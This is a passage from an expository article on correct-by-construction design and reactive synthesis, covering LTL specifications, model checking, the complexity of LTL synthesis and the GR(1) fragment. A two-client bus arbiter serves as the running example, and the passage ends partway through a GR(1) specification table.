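# Correct-by-construction synthesis from specifications as an alternative to verification after the fact

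## What does it mean for a system to be correct by construction?

A system is correct by construction when the method used to build it can only produce systems that satisfy their specification, a formal statement of what the system must do. More commonly, engineers build a program, circuit or controller by whatever means suit them, then try to prove that it meets its specification. This second step is called post hoc verification.

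In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), Edsger Dijkstra proposed controlling the process of writing a program so that it produces only "a priori correct" programs, as an alternative to establishing the correctness of given programs afterwards. He was partly concerned with labour. In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, quoted in the University of Texas at Austin's *Unit 3.1 Words of wisdom*, he argued that demanding a proof of a finished program only adds to the programmer's burden, and that the programmer should instead let "correctness proof and program grow hand in hand". He had some grounds for the complaint, since according to *Correct by construction* (2018), Hoare's method was then the only one available for structured programs, and people found it difficult to use in practice.

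Concurrency makes verification after the fact harder. The steps of concurrent processes can interleave in so many orders that Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, concluded that exhaustive testing is impossible. A proof covers every order, but someone has to find it, and any change to the design may invalidate it. If the designers had no proof in mind, the search for one starts from scratch. Deriving the design from the specification is meant to avoid that search, because the steps of the derivation already contain the argument for correctness.

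### An arbiter and its specification

Researchers often explain their methods with a small example, an arbiter that controls access to a resource shared by two clients, such as a communication bus. The clients request the resource by raising the signals r₁ and r₂, and the arbiter responds with the grant signals g₁ and g₂. It must never grant both clients at once, and it must eventually grant every request. The arbiter is a reactive system, meaning that it keeps responding to inputs forever. Its environment is whatever supplies those inputs, here the two clients, and the arbiter has no control over r₁ and r₂.

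"Never grant both" is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. "Grant every request eventually" is a liveness property, meaning that something good happens at some point. Lamport introduced this distinction for programs and noted that the two need quite different proof techniques. A safety proof typically uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer that holds up to b messages and another takes them out, and the invariant is that the number of messages in the buffer stays between 0 and b. An invariant is not enough to prove liveness, which usually requires a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever, such as the number of clients ahead in a queue.

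*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the division exact. It treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run in the set. For the arbiter, that beginning ends when both grants are on. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run in the set. A client that has waited a million steps may still get its grant on the next one, so no finite observation can refute the demand for an eventual grant. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "E₁ until E₂" splits into "nothing other than E₁ happens before E₂" (safety) and "E₂ eventually happens" (liveness).

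Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977, supplies a notation. An LTL formula describes infinite sequences of states, and in each state every basic statement, such as r₁, is either true or false. To the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) the logic adds operators about time:

- □p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.
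- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
- ○p, "next p": p is true at the following step.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

The arbiter's specification is then three lines joined by "and". *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) gives it in this form, as do many other works.

| LTL | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| □(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) | At every step, client 1 has no grant or client 2 has no grant. |
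| □(r₁ → ◇g₁) | At every step, if client 1 makes a request, then client 1 gets a grant at that step or a later one. |
| □(r₂ → ◇g₂) | At every step, if client 2 makes a request, then client 2 gets a grant at that step or a later one. |

The formula sets no deadline, so an arbiter that keeps each client waiting for a year satisfies it, provided the grant does come. It also doesn't require a separate grant for each request. If client 1 makes five requests before the arbiter responds, a single grant satisfies all five.

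### Model checking and its cost

Model checking automates verification after the fact. The designer supplies a finite-state model of the system and an LTL formula, and an algorithm decides whether every run of the model satisfies the formula. Suppose the designer has written an arbiter that grants client 1 whenever r₁ is on and grants client 2 only when r₂ alone is on. It never grants both clients at once. But if client 1 keeps r₁ on for ever, client 2 may wait for ever, and a model checker can return such a run as a counterexample, in the form of a finite path to a state in which client 2 is waiting, followed by a loop in which only client 1 gets grants.

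The standard algorithm looks for a violation directly. It translates the negation of the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break the specification, combines this automaton with the model, and searches the combined graph for a run that both allow. If there is none, the model is correct. The automaton can have exponentially many states in the length of the formula, so for a model M with |M| states and a formula φ of length |φ| the search takes time of order

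|M| · 2^O(|φ|),

which is linear in the number of states and exponential in the formula.

According to Kuhtz and Finkbeiner's *Weak Kripke Structures and LTL*, Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, and Lichtenstein and Pnueli then showed that this hardness comes from the formula alone. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner add that two distinct cycles within one group of mutually reachable states in the model are enough to make the problem this hard. An arbiter that returns to the same idle state after serving either client already has two such cycles.

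In practice the formula is rarely the obstacle. Specifications are usually short, as *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) observes, and Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, point out that engineers can write and examine a specification for verification one property at a time. The arbiter's three lines can go through the checker in three separate runs, each with a tiny formula. (Synthesis does not allow this. There, Ma'ayan and Maoz note, all the properties have to be considered together.)

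The obstacle is the size of the model, whose number of states is exponential in the number of its variables, since n Boolean variables can take 2ⁿ combinations of values. An arbiter that records which of its clients are waiting needs one bit per client. That makes 4 combinations for two clients, about a million for twenty, and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Computation that is linear in the number of states is therefore exponential in the size of the description the designer writes. Engineers call this state explosion. They reduce it by constructing only the part of the model that the search reaches, representing large sets of states compactly with decision diagrams, or using SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a Boolean formula can be made true. These techniques have made many real designs tractable, but in the worst case each new variable still doubles the state space.

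### Refinement, synthesis and templates

People apply the phrase "correct by construction" to three different practices, and any of them could produce the arbiter.

Stepwise refinement is the approach in Dijkstra's tradition. A designer starts from the specification and makes it more concrete one step at a time, proving at each step that the new version still satisfies the old one. Lamport recommended designing proof and program together in this way to make his method practical for larger programs. For the arbiter, the designer might first introduce a variable called "turn", which is either 1 or 2, and decide that only the client whose turn it is may get a grant. Since "turn" has one value at a time, the arbiter can never grant both clients at once, which satisfies the first line of the specification. Next, the designer decides that at every step the arbiter grants the client whose turn it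 is and passes the turn to the other. Each client now gets a grant at every other step, so no request waits longer than one step, which satisfies the two remaining lines. *X-by-Construction Meets AI* (ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as a refinement from specification to code, after which testing validates the process rather than finding bugs. Tools such as CorC support this work with sound refinement rules, and the approach has industrial users.

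In reactive synthesis, the user writes only an LTL specification, and an algorithm derives the system from it. The algorithm treats the task as a game between the system and its environment. It either returns a finite-state machine that satisfies the specification for every possible sequence of inputs or reports that no such machine exists. A specification is called realizable if some system can satisfy it against every behaviour of the environment, and a specification can be unrealizable without contradicting itself. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) gives an example in which an arbiter must grant every request but has an extra input, a, and may not issue a grant while a is off. Some runs satisfy this specification, for example one in which a is always on. But if the environment leaves a off forever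 after a request, no arbiter can both grant the request and obey the prohibition. The paper repairs the specification by adding the assumption □◇a, which means that at every step, a is on at that step or a later one.

A verified template fixes the form of a system in advance but leaves some parts open. One proof shows that every system of that form is safe as long as the open parts meet stated conditions. The arbiter's first refinement step already contains such a template. It allows a grant only to the client whose turn it is, but leaves open the rule for moving the turn. A programmer, a search procedure or a learned component can supply the rule, and none of them can make the arbiter grant both clients at once. The template does not guarantee liveness, which also requires the rule to give every waiting client its turn, and a grant with it, after finitely many steps. Someone must prove this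 for each rule or restrict the rules to a family for which it always holds.

Of the three practices, refinement needs a person who can carry out a proof at each step. Synthesis needs computing time and a specification that is complete on its own. A template needs one proof, which any number of later systems can reuse if they fit the template.

### What the guarantee rests on

However the arbiter comes about, the claim that it is correct depends on four things outside the derivation.

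Correctness here means only agreement with the specification. Balachander, Filiot and Raskin (2023), in *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, report that three synthesis tools, Acacia-Bonzai, BoSy and Strix, all return the same machine for the three lines above. Like the arbiter derived by hand, it ignores the requests and grants the two clients in alternation. This satisfies every line, but it also gives the resource to clients that never asked for it. Few designers would want that, yet the specification doesn't forbid it. The online demonstration of Strix adds three formulas to exclude unsolicited grants, and the tool then produces a machine with nine states, which Balachander and colleagues consider more complex than the problem needs. Kress-Gazit and Torfah call a specification complete if no system that satisfies it is wrong by the user's intent. They add that completeness has no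 formal definition, because it depends on what the user wanted. An algorithm therefore cannot certify that a specification is complete.

A specification may also include environment assumptions, which are conditions on the inputs that the system may rely on. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012) uses a stricter arbiter, which must answer each request at the next step: □(r₁ → ○g₁) and □(r₂ → ○g₂). If both clients ask at once, the arbiter would have to grant both, so the specification needs the assumption □¬(r₁ ∧ r₂), "the two clients never ask at the same step". The full specification has the form "if the assumption holds, the guarantees hold". An "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true, so after one simultaneous request, an arbiter that never grants anything again still satisfies the formula. The paper presents a synthesis algorithm that avoids this outcome.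 Its arbiter drops one of the two requests, grants the other, and meets all its guarantees again once the clients stop asking simultaneously. This is an improvement, but a designer has to ask for it because the formula alone does not require it.

The method must also be sound, meaning that whatever it produces satisfies the specification. A synthesizer is a large program and can have bugs, and a proof by hand can have gaps. One remedy is to run the synthesized machine through an independent model checker, which takes little compute when the machine is small but is itself verification after the fact.

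Lastly, the proof is about the arbiter as a mathematical object, but the clients use a physical arbiter, which also depends on a compiler or circuit generator, a processor, wires and a clock. If a wire drops a request, or the hardware samples its inputs too slowly to notice one, the physical arbiter can fail even though the proof is correct.

Post hoc verification depends on the same four things, with a checker in place of the synthesizer, so correctness by construction does not require less trust. Its claimed advantage is that it avoids the search for a proof of a finished design, with its exploding state space. That may remove the burden of verification, or the burden may return as more hours spent on the specification, a long synthesizer running time, or useful systems that no template can express. Whether these methods avoid the burden or only move it matters for bus arbiters, and matters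 more for the capable AI systems to which some researchers now hope to apply them.

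## How does reactive synthesis work, and why is its worst case doubly exponential?

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that takes a logical formula about a stream of inputs and a stream of outputs, and builds a circuit that satisfies the formula whatever the inputs are. Researchers now call this problem reactive synthesis. According to Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in theory in 1969. Their algorithm decides whether such a circuit exists, and constructs one if it does.

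The algorithm was far too slow to use. Its formulas belong to a logic called S1S, which has quantifiers over moments in time and over sets of moments. The algorithm translates a formula piece by piece into an automaton, and each negation can turn an automaton with n states into one with 2ⁿ. Starting from two states, four nested negations can lead to 4 states, 16, 65,536, and finally a number with almost 20,000 digits. Computer scientists call such growth non-elementary because no tower of exponents of fixed height bounds it for all formulas. In his 1974 thesis, Larry Stockmeyer predicted that "any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for the problem is foredoomed".

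In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning that an algorithm can solve it in doubly exponential time and that it is as hard as any other problem solvable in such time. Using LTL therefore reduces the stack of exponents to two, which is a large improvement. But Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) recall in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* that the result gave synthesis a reputation for being "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged many practitioners from trying it on any sizeable system.

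### The environment as an opponent

Before Pnueli and Rosner, two attempts to synthesize programs from temporal formulas reduced the task to checking satisfiability, meaning whether anything makes the formula true. Bloem and colleagues point out that this approach ignores the environment's role as an adversary.

The specification □(g₁ ↔ ○r₁) requires an arbiter to grant client 1 now exactly if client 1 makes a request at the next step. Many runs satisfy it, such as one where both signals stay on forever. In fact, for every complete sequence of requests, there is a sequence of grants that satisfies it. But the arbiter has to set g₁ before it sees the next r₁, and the environment can then give r₁ the opposite value. The specification is unrealizable because the arbiter would need to know the next request in advance.

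Realizability therefore asks for a strategy f, a function that computes each output from the inputs received so far. A specification φ is realizable if

there is an f such that, for every infinite input sequence x, the run (x, f(x)) satisfies φ.

A single strategy, fixed in advance, must work against every input sequence. The system wins its game against the environment if the resulting infinite run satisfies φ. In the version used below, the environment moves first at each step and the system responds within the same step.

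### From a formula to an automaton

Whether a run satisfies φ may depend on its whole infinite history, so this game can't be played on the formula directly. The algorithm first needs a finite automaton that reads the run step by step and stores only the information needed to determine whether φ holds.

A Büchi automaton is such a device, with finitely many states, some of them marked. It accepts an infinite run if it can pass through marked states infinitely often while reading the run. Two states are enough for "every request eventually gets a grant". The automaton is in the marked state p when no request is open and in the unmarked state q when one is. If a request never gets a grant, the automaton stays in q forever and rejects the run.

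For a general LTL formula of length n, each state of the automaton stores a set of subformulas that the rest of the run must still satisfy. A formula with n subformulas has 2ⁿ such sets, so the automaton can have 2^O(n) states, which is the first of the two exponentials.

These automata are usually nondeterministic, so one state and one input may allow several next states. The automaton accepts if any of its possible paths succeeds. This works for model checking, but solving a game on such an automaton can give the wrong answer. Michaud and Colange's *Reactive Synthesis from LTL Specification with Spot* gives a small example in which the automaton accepts every run, but only along a path that depends on correctly guessing whether the next input will be on or off. Every controller therefore satisfies the specification, yet the system loses the game because it has to commit to a guess and the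 environment can then choose the other input.

The second step therefore replaces the automaton with a deterministic one, which has exactly one next state for each combination of state and signals. Determinization is harder for infinite runs than for finite ones. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can recognize "from some point on, g₁ stays off" by guessing when that point has come, but no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognize it. Deterministic automata need a richer acceptance condition, usually parity. A parity automaton labels each state with a number, called its color, and accepts a run if the smallest color that occurs infinitely often is even. A Büchi automaton is the special case with color 0 on the marked states and color 1 on the others.

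In 1988 Shmuel Safra found a determinization construction whose growth is optimal up to constants in the exponent. It produces a Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs of state sets, and Nir Piterman later adapted it to produce a parity automaton. Michaud and Colange give the size of the parity version as O((N!)²) states and 2N colors for a Büchi automaton with N states. If N is exponential in the length of the formula, the number of states is doubly exponential. The table sets all constants to 1, so it shows how fast the size grows but does not predict the size for any particular formula.

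| Length of formula, n | Büchi states, N = 2ⁿ | Parity states, (N!)² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 576 |
| 3 | 8 | about 1.6 billion |
| 4 | 16 | about 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 32 | about 7 × 10⁷⁰ |

### From an automaton to a circuit

The game is played on the deterministic automaton. At a state q, the environment chooses inputs i, which leads to an intermediate position (q, i). The system then chooses outputs o, and the play moves to the one state that the automaton reaches from q on reading i and o. The play continues forever, and the system wins if the colors along the way satisfy the parity condition.

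From every position in a parity game, exactly one player has a winning strategy. That player always has a memoryless winning strategy, meaning one that depends only on the current position. Since there are finitely many positions, there are finitely many memoryless strategies, so an algorithm can determine which player wins from each position.

Nobody knows whether a polynomial algorithm for parity games exists. This doesn't affect the overall bound. Suppose the game has 2^(2^an) positions, for some constant a, and the solver takes time equal to that number raised to the power of the number of colors, which is about 2^bn. Then the total is

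(2^(2^an))^(2^bn) = 2^(2^an · 2^bn) = 2^(2^((a+b)n)),

which is still doubly exponential in n.

If the system wins from the initial position, its strategy is a finite-state machine. The machine's states are those of the automaton, and in each state it outputs what the strategy prescribes for the current input. To turn the machine into a circuit, the synthesizer numbers the states in binary, assigns a memory element to each bit, and adds logic gates that compute the outputs and the next state. A machine with 1.6 billion states needs only 31 bits of memory, but it may need a very large number of gates to compute its next state.

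### The arbiter as a game

The arbiter's three-line specification (never grant both clients at once, grant every request eventually) is simple enough to translate into a deterministic automaton by hand. The automaton keeps three bits. Two record whether client 1 and client 2 are waiting, and the third records which client to check next. The automaton moves from client 1 to client 2 when client 1 is not waiting, then back to client 1 when client 2 is not waiting, passing through a marked state as it returns. It completes infinitely many of these rounds if and only if no client waits forever. The three bits give eight states, and the ninth is a trap that the automaton enters if both grants are ever on at once. The environment has four possible inputs at each state, which adds 36 intermediate positions, so the game has 45 positions in all.

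A solver works backwards from the marked states to find every state from which the system can force another visit to a marked state, whatever the environment does. The system can do this from all eight states other than the trap by granting whichever client the automaton checks next. That client is then not waiting, so the check passes to the other client, and at most one more grant completes the round. The initial state is one of the eight, so the specification is realizable.

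The winning strategy uses only the third bit. Merging the states that agree on it leaves a machine with two states. As a circuit, this machine is a single memory bit that flips at every step, with g₁ wired to the bit and g₂ to its inverse. This is the alternating arbiter that synthesis tools return. It needs the bit because a machine with no memory must give the same output every time both clients request a grant, so if both keep requesting, one of them never gets one.

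Suppose the designer wants to rule out unrequested grants and adds □(g₁ → r₁) and □(g₂ → r₂), which allow a grant to a client only while that client is requesting it. No arbiter can satisfy the resulting specification. The environment can turn on both requests at the first step and keep both off from the second step on. The arbiter can grant at most one client at the first step, so at least one client is still owed a grant, and any later grant would come without a current request.

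Here it is useful that one player always wins. The solver doesn't merely fail to find an arbiter. It finds a winning strategy for the environment, and the designer can read off what went wrong, namely that a client may withdraw a request before getting a grant. If real clients never do this, the designer can state so as an environment assumption:

□((r₁ ∧ ¬g₁) → ○r₁), and the same for client 2.

In words, a client that requests and gets no grant is still requesting at the next step. The environment's trick now violates this assumption, so the environment loses the game if it uses it. The arbiter wins with one bit of memory, which records the client that has priority. If only one client requests, it gets the grant, and if both do, the client with priority gets it. Priority then goes to the other client. A client that is refused therefore has priority at the next step and, by assumption, is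 still requesting, so no client waits longer than one step. The drawback of this repair is that someone must make sure that every client on the bus holds its requests.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the worst case

The pipeline above takes doubly exponential time, and the lower bound shows that no method can do better in the worst case. *Reactive Synthesis: Branching Logics and Parameterized Systems* (2018) outlines the proof for LTL. The proof encodes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as a specification.

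The machine is alternating, which means that at some steps it accepts if at least one possible continuation accepts, and at others only if all of them do. Its computation can be played as a game in which the system chooses the continuation at the first kind of step and the environment chooses at the second. On an input of length n, the machine may use 2^(cn) memory cells, for some constant c, but the address of a cell takes only cn bits, so a short formula can describe the computation. The formula requires the system to produce a correct accepting computation whatever the environment chooses, and it is realizable exactly when the machine accepts. Alternating machines with exponential memory can solve every problem in 2EXPTIME, so a fast algorithm for LTL realizability would solve all of those problems fast. Some of them provably need doubly exponential time, so the bound doesn't depend on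 an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

There is a second and more tangible reason for the cost. Some short specifications have only enormous implementations. Finkbeiner and Klein (2016), in *Bounded Cycle Synthesis*, give a family of them. The system is a monitor that watches four groups of n input signals each, a, b, c and d, and has a single output s. The specification is

□(◇(every aᵢ → ◇bᵢ) → ◇(every cᵢ → ◇dᵢ)) ↔ □◇s,

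where "every" means that the condition in the brackets holds for all i from 1 to n. Roughly, aᵢ is a request that bᵢ answers, cᵢ is a request that dᵢ answers, and the monitor must raise s infinitely often exactly if the answering of a-requests is always accompanied by the answering of c-requests.

The monitor cannot determine in advance which of the open a-requests the environment will answer, so for each possible set of open a-requests it keeps a record of the c-requests that go with it. There are 2ⁿ such sets. Even at one bit per set, the memory can have 2^(2ⁿ) different contents, and the machine needs a separate state for each. That is 256 states for n = 3, about 4.3 billion for n = 5, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6, while the formula grows only in proportion to n. An algorithm that writes out the machine state by state therefore takes time at least proportional to the number of states.

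Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012), in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*, argue that counting states is a biased measure of an implementation's size. An n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states, but a program or circuit for it is tiny. So they ask whether every realizable specification has a small program, even if that program has many states. For LTL, the answer depends on open problems in complexity theory. If every realizable formula had a program of at most exponential size, an algorithm could guess the program and model-check it in exponential space. The complexity classes EXPSPACE and 2EXPTIME would then be equal, which few theorists expect. They also prove that programs of exponential size always exist if PSPACE equals EXPTIME, another equality that few believe.

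In the worst case, synthesis therefore requires enormous state graphs, and probably enormous programs too. Separately, just deciding whether a specification is realizable can take doubly exponential time, even though the answer is only yes or no.

### Searching for small systems first

These results concern the worst formulas of each length. An engineer's formula may have a small implementation, in which case constructing a large game before looking for it is wasteful. Bounded synthesis, which Sven Schewe and Bernd Finkbeiner introduced in 2007, looks for an implementation with one state, then two, and so on. *Reactive Synthesis* calls such methods output-sensitive because their running time depends on the size of the implementation as well as the size of the formula.

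The method avoids determinization by using the same nondeterministic automaton for violations as model checking does. This automaton is at most exponentially larger than the specification. A machine is correct if none of its runs passes through a marked state of the automaton infinitely often. To express this condition as a Boolean formula, the synthesizer assigns a number to every reachable pair of a machine state and an automaton state. The number may never fall along a transition, and it must rise whenever the transition enters a marked state. On a loop through a marked state, some number would have to be larger than itself, so a valid numbering exists if and only if the machine is correct. A SAT solver then searches for the machine's transitions, its outputs and the numbering at the same time, and the numbering it finds proves that the machine is correct.

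For the arbiter's original three lines, the violation automaton has four states. In the first, nothing has gone wrong. In the second, a request by client 1 is still open, and in the third, a request by client 2 is. The automaton enters the fourth if both grants are on. With a bound of one state, the solver reports that no solution exists, for the reason given earlier. With a bound of two, it can return the alternating arbiter. When the machine leaves client 1 without a grant, the pair for client 1's open request gets the number 1, and the grant at the next step ends that path through the automaton, so no number exceeds 1.

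A related method counts visits to marked states in a game, and the system must keep the count below a limit. Michaud and Colange give K = N^(2N+3) as a limit that always suffices for an automaton with N states. For the arbiter's four-state automaton, that is 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million. With the alternating arbiter, the count never exceeds 1 on any path, so a tool that tries small limits first finds it immediately. Most tools in the annual synthesis competition already used this incremental method when Michaud and Colange wrote.

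When a specification is unrealizable, the search for larger and larger machines ends only at the theoretical maximum size, which is doubly exponential and too large for any tool to reach in practice. But since either the system or the environment always has a winning strategy, a tool can search for a small environment strategy at the same time. For the version of the arbiter that forbids unsolicited grants, it would soon find the strategy of making one request and then withdrawing it.

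Small machines are also easier for people to read. Finkbeiner and Klein argue that a specification is often harder to understand than a program, so an engineer may well want to inspect the synthesized program to check that it does what was intended. They compared three implementations of one component of a bus controller from the AMBA standard for on-chip communication. The conventional tool Acacia+ produced an implementation with 14 states and 61 cycles, a cycle being a path that returns to its starting state. Bounded synthesis reduced this to 7 states and 19 cycles. When Finkbeiner and Klein bounded the cycles as well, they got 7 states and 7 cycles, the minimum, which is small enough for an engineer to inspect. However, their method could not handle specifications as large as those Acacia+ could.

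### What the worst case says about ordinary cases

Experience with synthesis tools gives some reason to doubt that the theoretical bounds predict practical performance. Michaud and Colange built ltlsynt on the full classical pipeline of determinization and parity games, which was widely believed to be impractical, and it came second in its track of the 2017 competition. They attribute this result to efficient handling of the automata. For instance, the tool attaches acceptance marks to transitions instead of states, which leaves fewer states after determinization. Its output can still be larger than necessary. For a specification that requires b infinitely often if and only if a occurs infinitely often, ltlsynt returned a machine with three states, although a single state that copies a to b would be enough.

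Synthesis problems with the same worst case can differ greatly in how hard they are in practice. According to *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018), synthesis for runs of finite length is 2EXPTIME-complete, like synthesis for infinite runs, but experiments had shown it to be much easier because it needs only automata on finite words, which are simpler to manipulate.

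None of this shows that typical cases are easy to solve. Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017) report in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* that the parity automaton "often grows very fast in practice", which is why they developed a different translation. Competition problems are also a selected sample, since people tend to submit specifications that someone might be able to solve. Finkbeiner claims only that realizable specifications often have reasonably small implementations in practice. *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* (2025) describes the working standard that follows from this claim, which is to synthesize most systems with acceptable time and memory and accept that some corner cases will fail. An alternative is to restrict the specification language so that the most computationally demanding steps never arise, as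 the fragment GR(1) does.

In practice, the length of a specification is a poor guide to how much computation synthesis will need. One more line may leave the size of the game unchanged or multiply it, and designers often have to run the tool to find out which.

### Systems in several parts

Everything so far assumes one system that sees all the inputs, but many real systems consist of parts that each see only some of them. In 1990 Pnueli and Rosner showed that synthesis for such systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can correctly determine for every specification whether an implementation exists. This is true even for two processes, if each receives its own input and they can't communicate.

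The problem is undecidable because each process lacks information about the other. The first must choose an output that is acceptable for every input the second may have received, and the second's output in turn depends on what the first may have received. A specification can use these chains of uncertainty to force the two processes to write out the computation of an arbitrary Turing machine. A synthesis algorithm could then decide whether that machine halts, which is impossible.

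Undecidability concerns the whole class of problems, and single instances can be easy. For example, the arbiter can be split into two boxes that share a clock, where one sees only r₁ and controls g₁, and the other sees only r₂ and controls g₂. If clients hold their requests, the boxes can work without any information about each other, even with the ban on unsolicited grants, because the first can answer its client on odd steps and the second on even steps.

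Synthesis is decidable for some classes of architecture, such as pipelines. In a pipeline, only the first process receives input from the environment and each process sends messages to the next, so the first knows everything that the later ones know. Schewe and Finkbeiner showed in 2005 that synthesis is decidable if and only if the architecture has no information fork, which is a pair of processes that each receive something from the environment that the other cannot deduce. A ring of four processes with links in both directions has no information fork, but a ring of five does. Even in the decidable cases, the running time is non-elementary in the number of processes, so it again involves the stack of exponents that LTL had removed.

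Processes that share all their information have the same view as long as every message arrives. Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* that message loss alone makes synthesis undecidable. In their model, two processes exchange their complete histories in every round, and the network always delivers at least one of the two messages. The sender cannot detect whether its message arrived. Each round has three possible outcomes (only the first message arrives, only the second, or both), so after ten rounds there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories. These form a chain in which, for each pair of neighbouring histories, one of the two processes cannot distinguish them. The proof uses this chain as memory, storing a counter's value c by marking a fraction 3^(−c) of the histories. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer.

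Bollig and colleagues also determine which restrictions on the network make the problem decidable again. They consider restrictions that a finite automaton can describe. Their condition is topological, but for these restrictions it is equivalent to a more practical one, that the two processes can agree on a common value within a bounded number of rounds, and can do so again after any history. Synthesis is decidable exactly when this holds, because the long chain of indistinguishable histories then breaks into pieces of limited size, which are too small to encode a counter. They supply machine-checked proofs of the main theorems.

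When synthesis is undecidable for an arrangement of processes, a designer can still search for small solutions. Fixing the number of states per process leaves finitely many candidates, and bounded synthesis can then be applied with a separate transition function for each process. *Bounded Synthesis of Synchronized Distributed Models from Lightweight Specifications* (2025) uses this idea in a loop that proposes implementations of the processes and learns from counterexamples. The method avoids constructing the global state space by reasoning about each process locally. Its prototype solved common case studies of distributed algorithms, although the number of shared variables may limit how far it scales. A failed search with such methods does not show that the specification is unrealizable, because there is no computable limit on how many states a solution might need.

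### Data without limits

Realizability can also be undecidable for a single process when its signals carry numbers of any size. The arbiter has only on-off signals, but a vehicle controller has to compare speeds and distances. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Counter Example Guided Reactive Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, study an extension of LTL whose basic statements can be comparisons such as y ≥ x, including comparisons with a variable's value at the previous step. Realizability for the full logic is undecidable.

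A published example shows how numbers cause trouble. The environment controls an integer x and the system an integer y. Whenever x is negative, the next y must be at least as large as the next x. Whenever x is zero or more, the current y must be smaller than the current x. The environment wins by playing −1 and then 1, since at the second step y would have to be both at least 1 and less than 1. A simple way to apply LTL tools is to replace each comparison with a Boolean variable. But this loses the fact that "y ≥ x" and "y < x" exclude each other, so an ordinary synthesizer would set both variables to true and declare the specification realizable.

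Rodríguez and colleagues' method starts from such a crude abstraction. It solves the abstract game, looks for moves in the solution that no actual numbers could carry out, adds a formula that rules them out, and tries again. If it stops, its result is correct. It always stops if the variables have bounded ranges, as they often do in embedded systems, or if the specification never compares values from different steps. Otherwise it may run forever.

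Liveness is especially hard for such loops. A tool can derive that adding 1 to x takes it from 3 to 4, and then from 4 to 5, without ever deriving that x will eventually exceed any given number. *sweap* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman, 2026) presents a tool for integer problems that adds such facts from the start and derives more by proving that certain loops must end. The tool also encodes numbers more compactly than older methods, which used one variable per comparison. The comparisons x ≤ 0, x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 10 divide the number line into four intervals, so two bits can identify the interval that contains x. This encoding reduces the complexity of the abstract game from doubly to singly exponential in the number of comparisons. The tool solves the abstract games with existing finite-state LTL synthesizers.

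Whether the tool terminates still depends on luck and engineering. Azzopardi and colleagues describe an unrealizable problem in which the system can count up and down as often as it likes before the environment makes its decisive move. In the usual abstraction, the environment must track the exact count to win, which takes infinitely many states, so the tool never finishes. If the system has to track the count instead, the environment has a simple finite strategy that the tool can find. In their own evaluation on benchmarks from the literature, sweap did better than its main rival.

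## What does the GR(1) fragment give up to become tractable?

The classical algorithm for LTL synthesis translates a formula into a deterministic automaton, which causes its doubly exponential blowup. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar proposed GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", a class of formulas that don't need this translation because each one already describes a game with a simple winning condition. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes GR(1) as one of the most widely adopted fragments of LTL for practical synthesis.

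### The form of a specification

In a GR(1) game, a state is one combination of values for all the signals, inputs and outputs alike. The specification has three parts for the environment and three matching parts for the system:

- Initial conditions, θₑ and θₛ, restrict the signals at the first step.
- Transition rules, ρₑ and ρₛ, restrict each later step. Given the current state, ρₑ determines which inputs the environment may choose next. Given the current state and those new inputs, ρₛ determines which outputs the system may choose.
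- Recurrence conditions must hold infinitely often. The environment has p₁, …, pₘ, which are assumptions, and the system has q₁, …, qₙ, which are its goals. Each describes a single state and contains no temporal operators.

Together they make the formula

(θₑ ∧ □ρₑ ∧ □◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (θₛ ∧ □ρₛ ∧ □◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ).

*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) uses the same form but also lets the conditions compare numbers and look a fixed number of steps ahead.

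The usual solver uses a stricter implication than ordinary logic does. As long as the environment has obeyed ρₑ so far, the system must obey ρₛ, even if violating ρₛ would later make one of the assumptions fail.

GR(1) is named after a larger class, the reactivity properties, which are conjunctions of pairs of the form "if p holds infinitely often, then q holds infinitely often". *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) explains that GR(1) allows only one such pair, hence the "1", but generalizes it by allowing several conditions on each side.

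The arbiter fits this form if its clients hold their requests until they get a grant. The version below also forbids grants that no client has requested.

| Part | Environment (the clients) | System (the arbiter) |
|---|---|---|
| First step | ¬r₁ ∧ ¬r₂ | ¬g₁ ∧ ¬g₂ |
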